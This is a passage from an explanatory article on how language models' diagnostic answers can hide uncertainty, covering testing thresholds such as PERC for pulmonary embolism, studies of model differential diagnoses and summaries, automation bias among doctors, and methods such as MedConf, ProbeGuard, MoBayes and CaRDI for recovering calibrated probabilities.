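If the probability of embolism is 4% before testing, a positive result raises it to 43%, well above the 9% treatment threshold, and a negative one lowers it to 0.4%. A test that can't move the probability across the treatment threshold is not worth doing. A book from the National Academies Press gives the example of a patient whose probability of heart disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one, so the test wouldn't affect the decision of a doctor who would treat at either probability.

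Sampling a model repeatedly can easily miss the embolism. Even if the model's probabilities were exactly right, all ten sampled answers would be muscle strain 35% of the time, and none would be embolism 66% of the time. If sharpening squared the probabilities and rescaled them to sum to 1, the probability of embolism would fall to 0.2%, a tenth of the testing threshold, and all ten answers would be muscle strain 94% of the time.

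Taking more samples may not reveal it either. To rule out with 95% confidence a 2% chance that the model answers "embolism", a tester needs 149 answers that all name something else. After the sharpening just described, about 75% of 149-answer samples would contain no "embolism" answers.

Even a well-calibrated score can hide a dangerous alternative. An agreement score of 0.90 for muscle strain would match the true probability exactly, but it wouldn't show what makes up the other 10%. If the only alternative were a bruised rib, the score would be the same and the patient would need no test for embolism. The doctor needs the probability of each dangerous condition, which a score based on the leading answer can't provide.

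### When it is right to ignore the alternative

Testing for every dangerous possibility would also harm patients. Among 1,000 patients like the one with chest pain, 40 have an embolism. The hypothetical test finds 36 of them but also gives false alarms for 48 patients without an embolism. If only 1% had an embolism, the test would find nine of the ten cases and give about 50 false alarms.

False alarms add up when a doctor tests for many rare diseases. Suppose a patient has a 0.5% chance of having each of ten diseases, and the doctor runs a separate test for each one with a 5% false positive rate. The chance that the patient has any of the diseases is about 5%, but the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

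Doctors have studied this trade-off closely for pulmonary embolism. In *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients*, Kline, Mitchell and colleagues (2004) used Pauker and Kassirer's method to estimate a testing threshold of 1.8% for the D-dimer, a blood test for clots. They developed a rule, PERC, to identify patients whose risk is below that threshold. The rule has eight questions, including whether the patient is 50 or older, has a fast pulse or has recently had surgery. If every answer is no and the doctor already thinks an embolism unlikely, the patient needs no test.

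Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, rounded the threshold to 2% and tested the rule in 13 emergency departments. According to Dachs, Endres and Graber (2013), in *Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria*, 15 of the 1,666 patients who answered no to every question had an embolism, or about 1%, and one died. Doctors who use the rule accept a few missed embolisms because testing everyone below the threshold should do more harm than good.

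Dachs and colleagues apply the rule to a 42-year-old woman who wakes with a sharp pain below her right shoulder blade. She has normal vital signs and none of the eight risk factors, so they recommend against a CT scan. Her most likely diagnosis could be muscle strain, like the invented patient's, but only the invented patient should have a test. If a model answered "muscle strain" ten times for each of them, the doctor couldn't tell from its answers which one needed the test.

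They also cite the PIOPED II study for a false-positive figure of 42% when low-risk patients have a CT scan. The figure makes sense only as a share of positive results, since a scan that wrongly found a clot in 42% of all low-risk patients would be useless. Even so, many low-risk patients with a positive scan could receive blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, for a clot they don't have.

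ACEP Now's *A Rational Approach to Pulmonary Embolism Evaluation* argues that doctors overestimate the probability of embolism and order many needless scans. It adds that embolism can be among a doctor's top three possible diagnoses even when the patient's risk is low. In a French trial it describes, using PERC reduced unnecessary scans by 8% compared with relying on the doctor's overall impression, and the rate of embolism over the next three months was similar.

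Favouring common illnesses is often right, but it becomes harmful when it hides a condition whose probability is above the threshold for testing or treatment. A model that exaggerates rare diseases could do as much harm as one that omits them, because it could also lead to the wrong decision about whether to test or treat.

### Can models list the alternatives?

A model asked for one diagnosis can't list an embolism as an alternative, so a fairer test asks for the whole differential diagnosis. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, all since superseded. The models worked through 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference, and gave 16,254 responses in all. For each case, they answered questions about the differential diagnosis, then about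 tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, receiving more information at each stage.

HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that, for all 21 models tested, failure rates often exceeded 0.80 on the differential diagnosis but were always below 0.40 on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, says all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information.

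These rates sound worse than they are, because most questions could have several correct options, and a model passed only if it chose every correct option and no incorrect one. A commentary on the website Peter Attia MD reports that accuracy on the differential was about 75% with partial credit, which is compatible with the failure rate. If a question has six options and a model judges each correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all six right only 18% of the time, a failure rate of 0.82. Rao and colleagues' regression, which used accuracy rather than failure, estimated that accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis than on the differential.

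Rao and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that models settle too early on one answer while clinicians keep several possibilities open. A model could fail by listing too many conditions or too few, and the failure rate doesn't distinguish the two. Omitting an embolism also counts as no worse than adding a harmless condition. The study had no clinicians for comparison, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the scores. They ran each case three times but did not report how often the three lists named the same conditions.

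An earlier study found that OpenAI's o1-preview could list dangerous alternatives well. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave the model the opening information from 18 teaching cases. Doctors had already agreed on each case's "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those too dangerous to overlook. The model listed a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than doctors or GPT-4 did.

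Brodeur and colleagues also compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors on 79 real emergency cases. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the doctors. By the time patients were admitted, o1's rate had risen to 79.7%. The doctors improved too, and o1's average lead over them was largest at triage.

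The two studies differ partly because they score long lists differently. Rao and colleagues penalised every incorrect addition, but Brodeur and colleagues counted the cannot-miss diagnoses in a list, which rewards a model for including more diagnoses. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, similarly criticises another part of Brodeur and colleagues' study, which scored treatment plans against 22 items without deducting points for unnecessary or wrong tests.

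Extra diagnoses on a list can harm patients. Marc Succi, the senior researcher on Rao and colleagues' study, told Medical Economics in *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) that a stroke patient might wait another hour for care while a model works through diagnoses that shouldn't be on the list. A better score would measure whether a list includes every condition above its testing threshold and leaves out those below it.

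Such a list would also need probabilities, because "embolism" in third place could mean 4% or 0.4%. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview's probability estimates were mostly similar to those of GPT-4, which had badly overestimated the chance of pneumonia and urinary infection in the same set of cases. A model can therefore name the right alternatives without showing which are likely enough to justify a test.

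### When "possible" disappears

Even if a doctor records the uncertainty correctly, a model may remove it when summarising the notes. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Possible or Definite?* with 1,200 hospital documents. They identified 9,184 statements about medical conditions and sorted them by wording into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, unresolved, and merely something to check. Three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it in plain language for the patient.

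The models' versions mentioned only 33% to 55% of the original conditions. Of those, they kept the original level of uncertainty for 34% to 46% and stated 38% to 45% as definite. They made a statement more uncertain at most about 2% of the time. Overall, only 11% to 24% of the original statements appeared with the same level of uncertainty (the product of the first two figures for each model and task), though a good summary has to leave some things out.

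For the patient with chest pain, either kind of change could lead to the wrong decision. If the summary omits "possible pulmonary embolism", the next doctor may not order the test. If it omits only the word "possible", the doctor may start treatment at once. The table shows that this is worse than doing nothing when the true probability is 4%.

Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements helped, especially with summaries. The share of statements that kept their original level of uncertainty rose to between 56% and 63% in summaries and between 43% and 48% in patient versions. When asked directly how uncertain each statement was, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 78% correctly, so it often identified uncertainty that it might not preserve in a summary.

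The figures are approximate because a program extracted the statements, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample to be correct. More than a third of the statements said that a condition was definitely absent, so the overall rates cover more than uncertain diagnoses. This loss also has a different cause from base-rate overfitting, since the uncertainty was already written in the notes and the models had only to copy it. Du and colleagues suggest that models learned to drop words expressing uncertainty from training text that leaves them out for simplicity.

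### When doctors follow the wrong answer

An alternative diagnosis that the model omits does less damage if the doctor thinks of it independently. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily, suggest that doctors can't be relied on to think of it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, each doctor worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into one group's advice, and that group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group whose advice was error-free.

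About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the advice. If the errors affected only those who read it, their loss would be about 20 points. But the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without a model. The inserted errors may also differ from those a model makes by favouring common illnesses.

The trial did not test agreement scores, but a doctor who saw that ten out of ten answers matched could plausibly trust a wrong diagnosis even more. That would be dangerous because unanimous answers can often be wrong on difficult cases.

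Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Doctors could come to trust a model in the same way if it is usually right about common illnesses, and then be less likely to question it when a patient has something rarer.

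Warnings about particular cases may help doctors who use AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and inserted serious errors into the advice for three. One group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of the advice's accuracy for each case, averaged across three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the doctors saw both kinds of information together, the trial didn't measure the separate effect of the case ratings.

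## Methods for recovering the uncertainty

A score based only on one model's answers cannot show how far those answers are from the truth. A method for recovering the hidden uncertainty therefore has to use something beyond those answers, such as medical references, evidence against the answer, separately stored base rates or more information from the patient.

### Scoring the evidence for a diagnosis

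Ren and colleagues compared 27 existing confidence scores, then built their own, MedConf. It takes the symptoms a doctor would expect with the proposed diagnosis and checks how many of them the patient has reported, rather than counting matching answers.

The example is again a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The model first proposes appendicitis. MedConf searches a collection of medical papers, textbooks and Wikipedia articles for that word and keeps the 15 most relevant passages, one of which mentions a "low-grade fever that may rise as the condition progresses". The model turns the passages into a list of expected symptoms and rates the importance of each, with fever rated moderate. It then marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said. Fever is supported, but decisive symptoms of appendicitis are missing, so the model gives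 a confidence of 30 out of 100. Agreement among 15 sampled answers for the same complaint was 0.67.

The method suits cases where the patient reports only a fever. Most of the expected symptoms of flu, such as a cough and aching muscles, would be missing, so the confidence should be low no matter how often the model answers "flu".

Across two models and three sets of cases, MedConf's AUROC ranged from 0.672 to 0.796. It beat the best other method in all six combinations, by 0.02 to 0.11. However, Ren and colleagues give two figures for Llama-3.1 on DDXPlus, 0.722 in the main comparison and 0.772 in a test of MedConf's components. The difference is about as large as MedConf's typical lead. In the component test, the AUROC fell to 0.639 without the importance ratings and to 0.670 without the search.

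In the test of when to stop questioning simulated patients, MedConf reached a diagnosis after 17.84 utterances on average and was right 36% of the time. The agreement method was right 30% of the time after 18.00 utterances. The stated-confidence method was also right 36% of the time but took 25.04 utterances, so MedConf's only advantage over it was a shorter conversation. These figures are consistent with a test of only 50 consultations, in which case the difference between 36% and 30% would be three patients.

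A more basic weakness is that MedConf checks one diagnosis without comparing it with alternatives. A patient who reports every expected symptom of flu would get a high score, even if the same symptoms fit COVID-19 almost as well. The score depends on how closely the patient resembles a typical case but not on how common the disease is. Doctors who rely on the representativeness heuristic make the same mistake. The last step also depends on the model's judgment, since no fixed formula turns the marked list into a number. Each score requires a search and several calls to the model, so the method is slower than reading off token probabilities.

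Developers can also train a model to check whether the evidence supports a diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes ConfiDx, a group of open models with 70 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned on hospital notes and diagnostic criteria. The models learned to flag notes that don't meet the criteria for their diagnosis. Before this training, the best model scored 5.7% at recognising uncertain cases, and afterwards the models scored 59% to 66%. They averaged 47% on diseases not in the training data and 50% on notes from another hospital system.

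Five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, scored 45% to 65% on published case reports, compared with 80% to 90% for ConfiDx. Newer models may do better. Medical experts who used ConfiDx recognised uncertainty 10.7% better than experts working alone. But the models correctly explained what was uncertain in only 21% to 25% of cases in the main test. Failing to meet the criteria for a heart attack also shows only that the diagnosis is unproven, not how probable the alternatives are.

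### Challenging a unanimous answer

Wang and colleagues, who counted how often eight matching answers were wrong, also developed ProbeGuard, a system for finding those errors. It examines the reasons behind the answers, then tests whether the model keeps its answers when given opposing evidence.

The first check is based on the assumption that a model's reasons will stay the same when its answers reflect real knowledge and vary when it is repeating a mistake. ProbeGuard takes the concluding claim from each of the eight explanations, and a second model estimates how strongly each claim implies each of the others. ProbeGuard keeps the lower of the two estimates for each pair, then averages them over all 28 pairs. The resulting score separated right from wrong unanimous answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on the medical questions in MMLU-Pro.

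For the second check, the model writes search queries to find support for other answers. The system retrieves documents with those queries and asks the question eight more times with the documents included. It also tells the model to play devil's advocate, but allows it to keep its answer. Across three exam sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original was wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right.

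Control tests on MedQA indicate that the opposing documents caused the changes. The devil's-advocate instruction alone changed none of the 746 unanimous answers, and irrelevant documents changed only 1.0% of the wrong ones. With the opposing documents and a neutral instruction, 12.0% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.6% of the right ones.

A changed answer is still more likely to have been right than wrong, because most unanimous answers are right. In the neutral version of the test, about 12 of the 100 wrong answers and 23 of the 646 right ones changed. The chance that an answer was wrong is about 34% if it changed and 12% if it didn't, compared with 13% overall. The probe is useful for choosing answers to review, but it misses most errors.

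Combining the two checks gave an AUROC of about 0.69 on both MedQA and MMLU-Pro. Adding the probability of the model's own text raised the MedQA figure to 0.73. The tendency to change answers also depends on the model, so a hospital couldn't use one model's results to interpret another's. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, changed up to 28.3% of its correct unanimous answers. On MedQA, the probe took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds to produce the original answers.

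The probe is also limited when the complaint is vague, because documents about pneumonia can correct the model's errors about the disease but can't show whether this patient has it. If flu reasonably remains the model's most probable diagnosis after it reads them, all eight answers will still be flu. The consensus will look sound, although only 45% of patients like the invented one have flu.

### What ProbeGuard guarantees

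ProbeGuard uses the combined score to decide which unanimous questions to answer and which to leave to a doctor. A hospital first sets the highest error rate it will accept. It then tries several cut-offs on questions with known answers and counts the errors among those that score above each cut-off.

Suppose the limit on the error rate is 15%, and the model gets 15 of the 200 questions that score above a cut-off wrong. If the true error rate were 15%, we would expect 30 errors, and 15 or fewer would occur in only about 1 in 1,000 such samples. The hospital can therefore be confident that the true rate is below the limit. Trying more cut-offs raises the chance that one passes by luck, so the test becomes stricter as more are tried. Among the cut-offs that pass, ProbeGuard chooses the one that lets it answer the most questions.

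With a 15% limit, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions on average, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. This limit is loose, because only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong. The main model could meet a 10% limit only after Wang and colleagues enlarged the calibration set to 875 questions. The system then answered 22% of the unanimous questions, and 6.5% of those answers were wrong.

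The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and later questions are independent draws from the same population, so a hospital that calibrated the system in summer couldn't rely on the limit during a flu epidemic. The limit also applies to the average over all answered questions. If 5% of those questions involved rare diseases, a model could get 90% of them wrong, along with 5% of the rest, and still meet a 10% limit. The hospital could therefore miss a preference for common illnesses unless it checked rare diseases separately.

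Wang and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and models with 8 billion parameters. Whether the probe works on open-ended diagnoses is unknown.

### Detecting a vague question

Another approach is to try to detect vague questions before the model answers them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Ambiguity* with AU-Probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. They created training examples by having GPT-4o rewrite clear medical exam questions vaguely, by removing details, using broader terms or adding mild contradictions.

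Each layer of a language model represents each token of a question as a long list of numbers. AU-Probe takes the last token's list at one layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the system asks the user for more detail. In one example, a user's question about how to treat an itchy red rash scored 0.82. The score fell to 0.39 when the user added that the rash had appeared after they tried a new lotion, wasn't spreading and came without a fever.

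Across four open models and three question sets, AU-Probe distinguished vague questions from clear ones with an AUROC between 0.887 and 0.9999. Semantic entropy scored between 0.45 and 0.62, and asking the model directly scored between 0.44 and 0.83. AU-Probe needed only 960 training examples. With it, the model took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 10 to 26 seconds for semantic entropy.

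These results may overstate how well the classifier works. GPT-4o wrote all the vague questions, while the clear ones came from exams, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style or shorter questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested a similar classifier on ordinary factual questions that GPT-4o had not rewritten, and it was much less accurate.

Liu and colleagues also simulated clarification by replacing each flagged question with its original, clear version. Accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points on average. But every question in this test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would have done about as well. The test also assumes that patients can supply everything in the original question, including findings that only a doctor could obtain.

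AU-Probe requires access to a model's internal states, which users of the leading commercial models don't have. Liu and colleagues also warn that it measures how clearly a question is written and doesn't measure whether the medical facts are complete. For example, "My temperature has been 38.5°C since yesterday" is precise but fits many diagnoses.

Users also can't tell from a vagueness score what to clarify. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) addresses this with ShaQ, which scores individual phrases. One model marks the ambiguous phrases, and another writes possible meanings for each. A third answers the question several times under every combination of meanings. ShaQ then calculates how much the entropy of the answers falls when each phrase has a definite meaning. Because that reduction can depend on which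 other phrases are already clear, ShaQ averages it over every order in which the phrases could be clarified. This average is the Shapley value, a concept from game theory.

ShaQ detected ambiguity better than semantic entropy on two general benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.66 against 0.57 and 0.78 against 0.58. The medical evidence consists of a few examples from simulated interviews. In one, ShaQ marked the phrase "pretty dark" in a description of phlegm, and the doctor next asked whether the phlegm contained blood. The method needs much more computation when a message contains many ambiguous phrases, since five phrases with two meanings each produce 32 combinations. It is also less suited to the fever problem, where the uncertainty comes from symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned, so there is no phrase to mark.

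### Correcting the base rates

If a model has learned the wrong base rates, we can sometimes correct its probabilities without retraining it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described a method for statistical classifiers in 2002. It follows from Bayes' rule, because each probability the model gives is proportional to the base rate it learned multiplied by the likelihood of the symptoms. Dividing by the learned base rate leaves the likelihood, which we can then multiply by the correct base rate:

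corrected probability ∝ model's probability × (target base rate ÷ training base rate)

Rescaling the results to sum to 1 completes the correction. This correction assumes that each disease causes the same symptoms equally often in both populations and that only the base rates differ.

The table applies the correction to the invented patient with a fever. The model has learned from text that mentions flu and pneumonia too often and colds too rarely, as in the earlier example. The last two rows show the same model at a sampling temperature of 0.2.

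| | Flu | Cold | Pneumonia | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Model with wrong base rates | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| After correction | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Same model at temperature 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.00002 |
| After correction | 0.98 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |

The correction works perfectly before sharpening but fails afterward. It makes a cold four times as probable relative to flu, but at the lower temperature it would need to make it 5,184 times as probable. It even makes flu slightly more probable, because it reduces the probability of pneumonia, which held most of the probability not assigned to flu.

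If we knew the sharpened probabilities exactly, we could reverse the effect of temperature and then correct the base rates. In practice, a tester who sees only sampled answers would get a diagnosis of a cold about once in 8,000 answers. If that diagnosis never appears in the sample, its estimated probability is zero, and it stays zero when the base-rate correction multiplies it by a ratio.

A language model's training base rates are also hard to determine, because they depend on how often diseases appear in text that developers rarely publish. Post-training can then change which diagnoses the model tends to give. None of the studies covered here has tested this correction on a language model's diagnoses.

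### Keeping the probabilities outside the language model

If a system stores its base rates outside the language model, nobody needs to work out what the model has learned. In *MoBayes*, the language model handles only the conversation, and an ordinary program calculates the probabilities from a table of base rates and of how often each disease causes each symptom.

The program starts with the base rates and chooses the question that should reduce its uncertainty the most. The language model puts that question into words and converts the patient's reply into a fixed format. A hesitant reply, such as "I think I had a fever", counts for less than a definite one. The program updates every disease's probability with Bayes' rule and chooses the next question. Once it has asked at least 12 questions, it gives a diagnosis when the leading disease's probability passes a chosen threshold. If no disease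 has passed the threshold when the questions run out, the program gives no diagnosis.

The researchers tested the system on 50 simulated DDXPlus patients, using the small model GPT-5.4-nano to handle the conversation. For comparison, GPT-5.4, a larger model that newer ones have since surpassed, questioned and diagnosed the patients alone. The table groups the 49 possible diseases by how common they are in DDXPlus and counts a refusal to answer as an error.

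| Diseases | Patients | Correct: MoBayes | Correct: GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 90% | 55% |
| Medium | 17 | 71% | 71% |
| Rare | 13 | 69% | 54% |

MoBayes did better overall, but it correctly diagnosed only two more patients with rare diseases. GPT-5.4 was about as accurate on rare diseases as on common ones, so these accuracy figures don't show a bias toward common diseases.

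MoBayes also had a large advantage in information. It took its probabilities from more than a million records produced by the same simulator as the test patients, while GPT-5.4 relied on general medical knowledge. To remove this advantage, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write the table of probabilities for a different set of 18 diseases, and simulated new patients from its estimates. MoBayes was then right for 70% of patients and GPT-5.4 alone for 72%. GPT-5.4-nano alone was right for only 52%, so the separate program helped the smaller model.

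With the model-written table, MoBayes did better than GPT-5.4 alone on rare diseases but worse on common ones. On a score that combines the share of patients who received a diagnosis with the accuracy of those diagnoses, MoBayes got 84 for rare diseases and 83 for common ones, while GPT-5.4 got 75 and 95. The pattern was the same in an experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although MoBayes led by only three points on rare diseases. A language model may therefore contain facts about rare diseases that it doesn't use consistently when it makes a diagnosis.

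Storing the base rates separately also lets researchers change them while keeping everything else the same. In one test on DDXPlus, researchers replaced the real rates with equal ones for all 49 diseases. Accuracy stayed at 70% for common diseases, fell from 76% to 65% for moderately common ones and rose from 62% to 77% for rare ones. Each change was a difference of only two patients, and overall accuracy remained 70%.

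Base rates mattered little in this test because the program made its diagnosis only after asking at least 12 questions. They would matter far more for a patient who had reported only a fever. A hospital could enter its own current rates, and the program would show the resulting probability of every disease on its list. This is the simplest form of prior-shift correction because there is no hidden base rate to estimate.

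Those probabilities still need checking. With GPT-5.4-nano, the program gave 34 of the 50 DDXPlus patients a leading diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.90, and 85% of these diagnoses were right. Accurate probabilities would imply at least 90%, though the shortfall could be due to chance in such a small group. But the program can be overconfident because it makes the same independence assumption as the word-counting method in *Counting Clues*. It also can't diagnose a disease that isn't in its table, and it ignores useful information that a patient volunteers in reply to a different question.

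### Choosing the next question

Methods that only measure uncertainty don't narrow the diagnosis. Asking the patient another question can, but the question that reduces uncertainty most isn't always the most useful for the patient's safety. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who may have acid reflux. A question that makes reflux more probable increases the system's confidence but may not settle whether acute coronary syndrome, a dangerous loss of blood supply to the heart, should stay on the list of possible diagnoses.

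Their system, CaRDI, returns a leading diagnosis and a list of alternatives, and chooses questions to reduce the expected loss from errors in either. In the main test, the loss was:

loss = ½ × (1 if the leading diagnosis is wrong, otherwise 0) + ½ × weighted share of the reference differential left out

Severe diseases count double in the second part. Suppose the only severe disease in the reference differential has 10% of the probability. An answer that leaves out only that disease misses 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or 18%, of the weighted probability. If its leading diagnosis is right, the total loss is 0.09.

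The right diagnosis isn't known during a consultation, so CaRDI estimates the loss from its own probabilities. These estimates tend to be too low. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured how far the actual loss exceeded the estimate in separate cases with known diagnoses, then added a margin to cover most such errors. The actual loss exceeded the estimate for 37% of patients without the margin and 7% with it. CaRDI simulates the patient's possible replies, sometimes several questions ahead, and stops when the expected benefit of another question no longer justifies asking it.

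The test used 490 DDXPlus patients and began with each patient's age, sex and one positive finding, much like the fever example. With only this information, the leading diagnosis was right about 33% of the time. CaRDI was right 96% to 97% of the time after about 3.6 questions, while the most accurate competing method was right 87% of the time after about 4.0. In a harder test on medical exam questions with missing details, CaRDI's accuracy was 66.9% and the best competing method's was 63.5%, each after about six questions.

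The DDXPlus figures probably overstate how well CaRDI would perform in a clinic because its probabilities, like those of MoBayes, came from the simulator that produced the test patients. Switching between three language models changed CaRDI's accuracy by less than one percentage point, which suggests that its accuracy depended mostly on those probabilities.

Choosing questions by expected loss mainly improved the list of alternatives. When CaRDI chose questions to reduce entropy instead, its leading diagnosis was right about as often, but its average loss rose from 0.059 to 0.075 and its measure of omitted severe diseases from 30% to 39%.

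CaRDI listed an average of 15.2 diagnoses out of 49 possible diseases, while the competing method with the lowest loss listed 3.8. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this difference explains much of CaRDI's advantage. When both methods listed three diagnoses, CaRDI's loss was only about 13% lower. The loss formula doesn't penalize unnecessary diagnoses, although a doctor who tested for all 15 could do considerable harm.

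The margin's mathematical guarantee applies when the number of questions is fixed in advance, and it assumes that new patients resemble the calibration cases. CaRDI determines when to stop during questioning, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the point at which it gives a diagnosis.

### Asking for a differential diagnosis with probabilities

The easiest method is to ask the model for a ranked differential diagnosis with a probability for each condition. This needs only one answer and works with any chatbot. It may also avoid some of the collapse in sampled answers, since in Jang and colleagues' tests GPT-4o could describe probabilities that its choices didn't follow.

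However, listing possible diagnoses can't correct a wrong base rate. For example, a list that included GPT-4's inflated estimate for pneumonia would show that other diagnoses were possible but would greatly understate their probability.

The best recent evidence on stated probabilities concerns single answers. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties and asked how certain they were of each answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 6 percentage points, and largest for GPT-4o, at 12.7. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. Newer models have since replaced all six.

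Calibration also varied by subject. The average gap was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, although Boie and colleagues did not control for the difficulty of the questions.

Small gaps between stated confidence and accuracy on such a test don't show that a model can recognise an uncertain case. The models answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly. A model that was right 90% of the time and always stated 90% confidence would have no gap, even though it would state the same confidence for a patient with an unexplained fever.

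Ren and colleagues tested a prompt closer to a differential diagnosis, in which the model considers several candidate answers when stating its confidence. As patients revealed more information, the correlation between this confidence and accuracy was 0.27 to 0.81, depending on the model and the cases. Asking for confidence in a single diagnosis gave a higher correlation in every comparison. These correlations don't measure whether the stated probabilities were right.

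None of these studies measures whether the probabilities in a model's differential are calibrated. Researchers could test this by collecting all the patients for whom a model gave pneumonia a probability of 10% to 20% and counting how many had it. They would need to repeat the count for other diseases and probabilities, and separately for patients with vague symptoms.
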